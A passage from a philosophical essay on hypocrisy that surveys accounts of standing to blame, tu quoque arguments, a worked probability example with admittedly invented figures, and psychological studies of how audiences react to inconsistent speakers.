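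The husband cares about the notes and blames himself, so he isn't a hypocrite. Even so, he can't be righteously indignant with his wife or resent her, because both emotions would misrepresent the situation. Reis-Dennis understands righteous indignation as looking down on someone from a position of purity, and the husband isn't above his wife. If he thinks he is, his vice is conceit. Reis-Dennis understands resentment as a response to a wrong that has raised the wrongdoer above the victim, and as an attempt to bring them level again, but the husband and wife are already level.

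Other negative reactions can still be reasonable. A police officer who has planted evidence can reasonably distrust a partner he sees doing it, because distrust doesn't imply that either of them is better. Even resentment is sometimes still reasonable. At the summer camp Reis-Dennis attended, the boys in a bunk picked a new victim each year, and the old victim happily joined in. A boy who had bullied someone last summer could reasonably resent most of his tormentors this summer, because they had pushed him below them. He had much weaker grounds for resenting last year's victim, who was only getting even.

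This is the most convincing of the alternatives. It explains why Obama's regret doesn't entitle him to a rebuke, and it can account for hypercrisy, since Adrian can disapprove of Beth's theft without looking down on her. It is weaker in holding that blame involves a claim to purity. People can be horrified by cruelty without comparing themselves to the person responsible. Keegan, who interrupts his own partner, might be furious on Ira's behalf without thinking himself better than Ian. Reis-Dennis seems committed to allowing that anger, which Todd would not allow.

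Yaure also gives up the idea that standing is a status of its own. He treats the usual conditions on standing as proxies for whether blame is accurate and proportionate, which is often harder to tell than whether the critic does the same thing. A challenge to the critic's standing therefore continues the conversation about the wrong and is meant to bring the two people to a shared understanding of it.

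Yaure tests this on a man who regularly berates waiters without remorse and then blames a friend for doing it once. The friend concedes that the waiter could demand an apology but denies that this man can. Yaure thinks the friend is objecting to a lack of proportion, since the man is treating one outburst as worse than his own long habit. But if the same anger would be proportionate from another diner, it is proportionate to the outburst. The man's leniency towards himself is disproportionate, but that is a fact about the critic, and Yaure wanted to avoid relying on such facts.

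Yaure also asks whether a hypocrite's blame is still objectionable when it is accurate and proportionate. A careless driver, riding as a passenger, tells off a friend for taking a corner so fast that the car nearly hits the barrier. "You're one to talk!" does seem a feeble answer, but the passenger's own life is at risk, which would give almost anyone a claim to be heard.

### What the person blamed may do

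Suppose hypocrites do lose their standing. In *Dismissing Blame*, Snedegar (2024) distinguishes three responses to blame. People who accept blame agree that they are blameworthy, and they usually feel guilty and apologise. People who reject it deny that they are blameworthy. People who dismiss it may agree that they did wrong, but they won't discuss it with this critic. Snedegar thinks they are refusing the critic's demand that they express remorse to him.

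This is narrower than ignoring what the critic says, and it offers an answer to Bell's worry about attacking the person. As Tognazzini puts it, the wrongdoer can be on the hook without being on "the blamer's hook". He relies on a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that it hurts, which is a reason for him to move whether or not you mention it. You can also demand that he move, and because you have the authority to demand it, your demand gives him a second reason. Blame usually does both. A hypocrite can still point out the wrong, but his demand for an answer adds no further reason. In an example from Gary Watson, a man orders you not to park on the public street outside his house. His order gives you no reason to park elsewhere, though you may have other reasons to.

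Ori Herstein, whose conclusion Tognazzini describes as very similar to his own, understands standing in terms of a permission to deflect reasons. When people make demands without standing, we may set aside the reason that the demand would normally give us, without weighing it against anything else. The man who lied to Pam to get out of a job may therefore refuse to explain himself to the colleague who told Pam the same lie. He may also answer her, since he is permitted to deflect her demand but not required to. But his reasons to own up to Pam don't come from his colleague's demand, so he can't deflect them.

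Tognazzini admits that he doesn't know why critics lose their authority by doing what they criticize. His account makes sense of the loss of standing, but Bell can still ask why hypocrisy causes it.

A more modest response is to insist that the critic accept blame too. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, sets aside the question of standing and argues that accurate hypocritical blame is often better than silence, but still wrong because the critic could have done something better. In his example, Amy has publicly abused someone with a racist insult and Blake has done the same with a casteist one. If Blake blames Amy, he should be willing to discuss both insults. They may learn from each other how people come to do such things and how to apologise properly, and Amy is less likely to feel that he is claiming to be morally superior.

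Amy can combine the two responses by raising Blake's insult first. If he is willing to talk about it, she has much less reason to refuse to talk about hers. If he isn't, she can decline to answer to him.

Neither response affects what she owes the person she insulted. Amy and Blake each owe a victim an apology, whatever the other has done. The case is harder when the hypocrite is also the victim. In an example from Cristina Roadevin that Fritz and Miller discuss, Laura has an affair with Harvey's best friend and lies about it. Harvey once cheated on Laura and has never apologised. Roadevin thinks he must settle his own "moral debt" before he can demand an explanation. Even if that is right, Laura owes Harvey an apology because she betrayed him, and she would owe it even if he had never asked. His hypocrisy may entitle her to refuse his demand, but not to treat the affair as settled.

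All this concerns blame, and it isn't always clear when someone is blaming. Tognazzini once told his partner about the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people ought to give away a lot of their money. She asked how much Singer gives away. Tognazzini at first thought the question was irrelevant, but later decided that she had heard the conclusion as blame, while he had heard it as something closer to advice. Her question was a fair response to blame. Political speech can often be heard as either.

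### Hypocrisy charges in politics

Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, define hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their conduct and their judgements. Moral authority, in their sense, is the social position of someone whose moral judgements a community takes especially seriously. It differs from a right to blame, which a person could have without anyone's esteem.

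They think that charges of hypocrisy are useful where people disagree deeply about morality. Two people who disagree about homosexuality can agree that a homophobic senator with a secret gay life has discredited himself. The stricter a public figure's judgements, the easier it is to fall short of them. Fear of being called a hypocrite should therefore encourage people to soften their condemnations, and the harshest moralists should tend to lose influence.

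O'Brien and Whelan doubt both claims. They argue that people mostly notice hypocrisy in those they already dislike. Craig's critics saw a fraud, while his supporters could see a man who believed in the right principle but was too weak to keep to it. O'Brien and Whelan also object that accusing someone of hypocrisy distracts from the issue while seeming decisive. For example, when an Oxford student on a Rhodes scholarship campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes, some opponents treated the scholarship as settling whether the statue should stay.

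Fear of being accused of hypocrisy doesn't reliably make people gentler either. The easiest way to avoid the accusation is to say nothing, and another is to give up the standard. Many democracies preach human rights and violate them, and they could escape the accusation if they stopped preaching. Critics can also defend themselves by being open about their own conduct, but O'Brien and Whelan point out that this may mean giving up their privacy. A politician who opposes private schools might have to reveal her child's disabilities to explain why the child attends one. A woman who campaigns for abortion rights might face demands for her own medical history.

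O'Brien and Whelan have the stronger argument when the dispute is over a policy, but their case is weaker when a politician is condemning people. A senator who proposes a law deserves a reply about the law. But if he also tells gay constituents that they should be ashamed of themselves, when he lives as they do, they can reasonably say that they don't answer to him.

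## When inconsistency is evidence about the speaker or the claim

A father tells his son not to smoke, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes too and has no right to lecture anyone. This challenges the father's standing, but as Cohen noted, a critic without standing may still be telling the truth. The son may also take his father's habit as a reason to doubt the advice.

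Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, separates two arguments the son could have in mind. One is the textbook fallacy that smoking must be harmless because his father smokes. This fails because cigarettes damage the father's lungs whatever he says about them. The other argument is better:

1. The father advises against smoking.
2. He smokes.
3. So he doesn't sincerely believe his own advice.
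4. People are authorities on a question only if they say what they really think.
5. So the father is not an authority on whether to smoke.

The conclusion concerns only the father's credibility, not whether smoking is harmful. His credibility matters to a son who has little other evidence.

### When actions speak louder than words

The weak point is the step from the father's conduct to his insincerity. Aikin restricts it in three ways, each with an example.

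The circumstances must be similar. A child who has to be in bed by 7:30 complains that his father stays up much later, but adults need less sleep, so the father can sincerely believe in both bedtimes. The conduct must also be a regular habit. Suppose a woman who thinks eating meat is wrong eats a plate of ribs at the world's greatest barbecue. This one lapse hardly shows that she was lying about her principles, but Aikin would doubt her if she regularly stopped there for lunch. Finally, the conduct must be close in time to the claim. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has probably just changed his mind, and as a child he may not have had much choice about church.

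Requiring a habit deals with weakness of will less well than Aikin suggests. It excludes the single lapse, but some weaknesses last for decades. An addicted smoker who sincerely thinks smoking is harmful will still smoke every day. Aikin himself points out that when a father keeps smoking against his own judgement, his smoking is evidence that smoking is addictive, which was half of what the father told his son.

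Conduct can also cast doubt on a speaker's competence. If the father drinks too much and chases women, his son might reasonably wonder whether he knows much about living well. But the failing has to be relevant. William Bennett, an American conservative who campaigned for traditional virtues, was a gambler, but Aikin thinks this cast little doubt on what he said about honesty.

Suppose the father gives his son medical studies. His sincerity now seems irrelevant, because the son can read them. Aikin replies that an insincere speaker may have picked the studies that suit him and left out the rest. That is a good reason for the son to look for other studies, but it no longer applies once he has found them.

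### Can hypocrisy show that a proposal is unworkable?

Aikin also argues that inconsistency can be evidence against the advice itself. The conservative writer Peter Schweizer asked how liberals' prescriptions could work for everyone else if they don't work for the liberals who propose them. In Aikin's version of this argument, people who recommend a plan have a motive to follow it. If they also have the means, and their circumstances are the ones the plan is meant for, then their regular failure to follow it suggests that nobody can, and therefore that nobody ought to.

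This is an argument by elimination, and it omits weakness of will from the alternatives. A rich man with a gym in his basement who praises exercise but never does any hasn't shown that exercise is impracticable. If many determined people had tried to follow the plan and failed, that would be much better evidence.

The argument also goes wrong when the goal depends on many people acting together. Critics of Al Gore, the former US vice president who made a film about global warming, often point out how much he flies. Aikin compares Gore to a passenger during a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber. The passengers would overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but one who tried it alone would be shot, so the passenger who suggested it isn't a hypocrite for staying in his seat.

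Aikin adds that Gore's flights may even support his case. If a rich and motivated campaigner can't do his work without burning a lot of fuel, that shows how few alternatives governments and industry have developed. Aikin calls turning the charge around like this "tu quoque judo". It works only for things Gore can't avoid, not for luxuries he could easily give up.

### Moral claims and factual claims

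The economist Bryan Caplan offers a different test in *You Don't Believe You!* He contrasts two people who eat meat, one who says that everyone is morally obliged to be vegan and one who says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier. Caplan calls the first normative hypocrisy, because the person's conduct clashes with a moral view, and the second positive hypocrisy, because it clashes with a factual view.

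When a speaker says that people morally ought to eat vegan food but eats something else, the obvious explanation is that she isn't very good at doing what she thinks is right. Most people aren't, so her dinner is weak evidence of whether she believes what she says. But someone who thought vegan food was better in every way would have no reason to eat anything else. If a speaker makes that claim and still eats other food, Caplan concludes that she doesn't believe it, and he asks why anyone else should.

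This inference relies on revealed preference, which is what people's choices, rather than their words, indicate they want or believe. Caplan allows exceptions for speakers who are extremely stupid and for inconsistencies that are hard to notice, such as when a dish that looks vegan contains meat.

The exceptions should be broader. "Smoking is bad for you" is a factual claim, and millions of people believe it and smoke. Caplan's vegan example works because the claim covers taste, price and health, which leaves the speaker no motive to eat meat, while the smoker still has a motive to smoke. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the conduct would be if the speaker did believe the claim, and whether the claim is factual or moral is only a rough guide to that likelihood.

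Some of Caplan's other examples have the same problem. He mentions people who say "This is the best country in the world, I'd never leave" and then leave. Perhaps they never believed it, but they may also have changed their minds.

### An example with numbers

How much should a speaker's inconsistency change a listener's mind? Suppose Nora tells a colleague that the train to work is quicker, cheaper and more comfortable than driving, and he then learns that she drives. The numbers that follow are invented.

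Before the colleague hears about the car, he is 90% sure that Nora believes what she said and 50% sure that it is true. He treats her belief as some evidence for the claim, so he thinks the claim is 52.8% likely to be true if she believes it and 25% likely if she doesn't. (These figures match his overall 50%, since 0.9 × 52.8% + 0.1 × 25% is about 50%.) He also thinks there is a 20% chance she would drive if she believed the claim, perhaps because she has to collect a child, and a 95% chance if she didn't.

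The chance that she believes the claim and drives is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The chance that she doesn't believe it and drives is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. Now that he knows she drives, the probability that she believes the claim is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.095), or about 65%. If her driving is evidence about the claim only because it is evidence about what she believes, the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.65 × 0.528 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 43%.

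Suppose Nora had instead said that driving to work is wrong when there is a train. People often do what they think is wrong, so her colleague now assigns a probability of 0.6, instead of 0.2, to her driving if she believes the claim. Everything else stays the same.

| What the colleague knows | Nora believes the claim | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Only what she said | 90% | 50% |
| She drives (factual claim) | 65% | 43% |
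| She drives (moral claim) | 85% | 49% |
| She drives (factual claim), and he has evidence that makes her opinion irrelevant | 65% | 50% |

In the last row, the colleague has kept careful records of both journeys, and the records support each side equally. Nora's opinion adds nothing to them, so the claim has a probability of 0.5 whether or not she believes it. He should still become less confident that she was sincere, but his view of the train shouldn't change, because 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.5.

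The same method explains what Caplan calls the argument from conscience. If a person has a long record of keeping to demanding moral principles, her breaking one is a reason to doubt that she believes in it. Suppose Nora has given up meat, flying and a third of her salary on principle. Her colleague might then put the chance that she would drive while thinking it wrong at 0.2, and the moral case would give the same results as the factual one. Caplan admits that such a person may instead be a little less scrupulous than people thought.

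Inconsistency is weaker evidence when the speaker may have changed her mind. If the colleague knows only that Nora drove ten years ago, that may be about as likely whether or not she believes the claim now, so he should ignore it. Her driving is also weak evidence when she can't achieve her goal alone. If Nora wants the government to tax drivers in order to reduce traffic, leaving her own car at home would barely reduce it, so her colleague might expect her to drive with probability 0.9 even if she is sincere. Learning that she drives would then lower his confidence in her sincerity only from 90% to 89.5%.

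### When almost everyone is a hypocrite

Caplan thinks hypocrisy can be stronger evidence when it is widespread. In *The Argument from Hypocrisy*, he considers an act that many people call wrong and that almost all of them commit. Sincere moral beliefs have some effect on behaviour, and few people knowingly live as villains. So if people say everyone must give all their surplus wealth to the poor, but give an average of 3% of their own, they probably have little confidence in what they say. Caplan adds that people are biased towards their own side, so if even a view's supporters can't convince themselves of it, it is probably false.

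Caplan presents this as a way of shifting probabilities, not as a proof. But the argument leaves out an opposing bias, since people like to think that whatever they are doing is acceptable. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery while keeping hundreds of people enslaved. Caplan's argument would count the conduct of slaveholders like Jefferson as evidence that slavery wasn't wrong. But slaveholders had every motive to believe that slavery was fine, and the fact that some of them couldn't believe it seems like better evidence that it was wrong.

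The argument is also weak when a goal requires cooperation. Caplan was writing about a dispute over how little Americans voluntarily donate to their government. Someone who supports higher taxes may decline to donate because her cheque would make no noticeable difference, whereas a tax would raise billions. Her view that everyone should have to pay is compatible with thinking that nobody should pay alone.

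### Hypocrites as witnesses and advisers

In *The Character of the Hypocrite*, Bloomfield distinguishes people who sometimes act hypocritically, as nearly everyone does, from people for whom hypocrisy is a settled trait. The latter say whatever benefits them, so he thinks their testimony is accurate only by accident. He adds that the trait is a matter of degree and usually affects only part of a person's life, so a politician may be a hypocrite at work but honest at home.

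Bloomfield imagines an expert witness who attacks a rival's technique while using it himself. Bloomfield thinks the court should question everything this witness says. That seems right, but the court still doesn't know whether the technique is any good. The witness may be unfair to his rival, or his own results may be as bad as he says his rival's are.

Bloomfield also claims that the cause of hypocrisy doesn't matter, and that weak-willed hypocrites are as untrustworthy as manipulative ones. This goes too far, because an alcoholic who warns a friend about drinking may be unreliable only about how much he himself drinks.

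Sometimes the inconsistency is only hypothetical. Opponents of the death penalty are often told that they would change their minds if someone murdered their child. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011) argue in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* that such a reply is relevant only if the imagined position is a better one to judge from. Grief makes it harder to judge what punishment is proportionate, so the reply fails. But if a football fan would recognise that his team plays dirty were he not a supporter, that is a good reason to discount his defence of the team.

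In the blog post *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, Abram Demski says that he hesitates to recommend getting a driving licence because he doesn't have one, although this has almost no bearing on whether someone else should get one. He thinks that whether people follow their own advice is a weak test of the advice, because what works for one person often doesn't work for another, and people can learn what is good for them without yet managing to do it.

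The Nora example supports him. If her colleague had learned that she takes the train, he would have become almost certain that she believed her claim. But the probability that the claim was true would have risen only to about 53%, because Nora is not much of an authority on trains, even if she is sincere.

A commenter called Said objects that Demski assumes people are mostly trying to help. Said argues that people gain admiration for recommending something difficult, even if they don't do it themselves and leave others to bear the burden. Demski replies that listeners can look at the reasons offered, such as studies on the benefits of exercise. He later concedes that hypocrisy matters more when people are proposing norms, because a hypocrite can promote rules that suit him, and it may be hard to object to them except by pointing out his hypocrisy. This distinction is sensible, because a friend's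 suggested diet can be judged on its merits, while someone who wants to make a rule for everybody should expect questions about whether he means to keep it.

### How people react

Experiments on inconsistency measure how people react to it, not how they should react. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys about climate researchers who give advice on saving energy. Each participant read one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of such a researcher and rated the researcher's credibility. On a scale from −1 to +1, researchers who used little energy at home averaged +0.55, and those who used a lot averaged 0.00.

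In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and got averages of +0.51 and +0.07. The researcher's high energy use also reduced support for most of the recommended policies, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. As in the Nora example, people lost more confidence in the speaker than in the proposal.

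Part of the fall in the credibility score came from how it was measured, because one of its six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice. But that statement alone could lower the score by at most a third of a point, less than the fall in either study. Participants also had some reason to trust the researcher less, since most of them couldn't check the science themselves. A scientist's home energy use seems a weaker reason to oppose a carbon tax than to distrust the scientist.

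According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, participants reacted more strongly to a researcher's energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's emissions. This makes more sense as a judgement about sincerity than about the size of the inconsistency, because a researcher may have to fly for work but doesn't have to keep an inefficient fridge.

Participants also forgave past behavior. In a further experiment with 1,772 people, they found researchers who had cut their flying or home energy use about as credible as those with low footprints. In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Attari advises advocates to "be the change they wish to see". That is good advice for persuading people, whatever it implies about the evidence.

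In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong gives the impression that the speaker doesn't commit it, and in a hypocrite's case that impression is false. In the first of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read four stories about doping, cheating in an exam, missing a deadline and infidelity. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved.

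In another experiment, people had a lower opinion of someone who condemned illegal music downloads while downloading music than of someone who falsely denied doing it. But participants thought no worse of "honest hypocrites", who condemn a kind of behaviour but admit that they sometimes engage in it, than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to a different but equally serious wrong didn't improve participants' opinion of a hypocrite. So the dislike seems to be a response to deception more than to inconsistency. Honest hypocrites may still lack standing to blame, since a person can admit a fault and be in no position to demand that others apologize for it.

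People may also look for hypocrisy selectively. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that they are most likely to point out inconsistencies when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, they should discount what they find. Almost everyone is inconsistent about something, so a listener who searches a speaker's life for an inconsistency will probably find one whether or not the speaker is sincere.

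Undetected hypocrisy can mislead people about morality as well as about the hypocrite. Suppose all the other parents in a mother's group falsely claim that they never shout at their children. If she shouts at hers, she will conclude that the standard is easy enough for everyone else and that she is unusually bad. If the others had been honest, she would have had some evidence that the standard is too demanding, although they might just have been bad at keeping their tempers.
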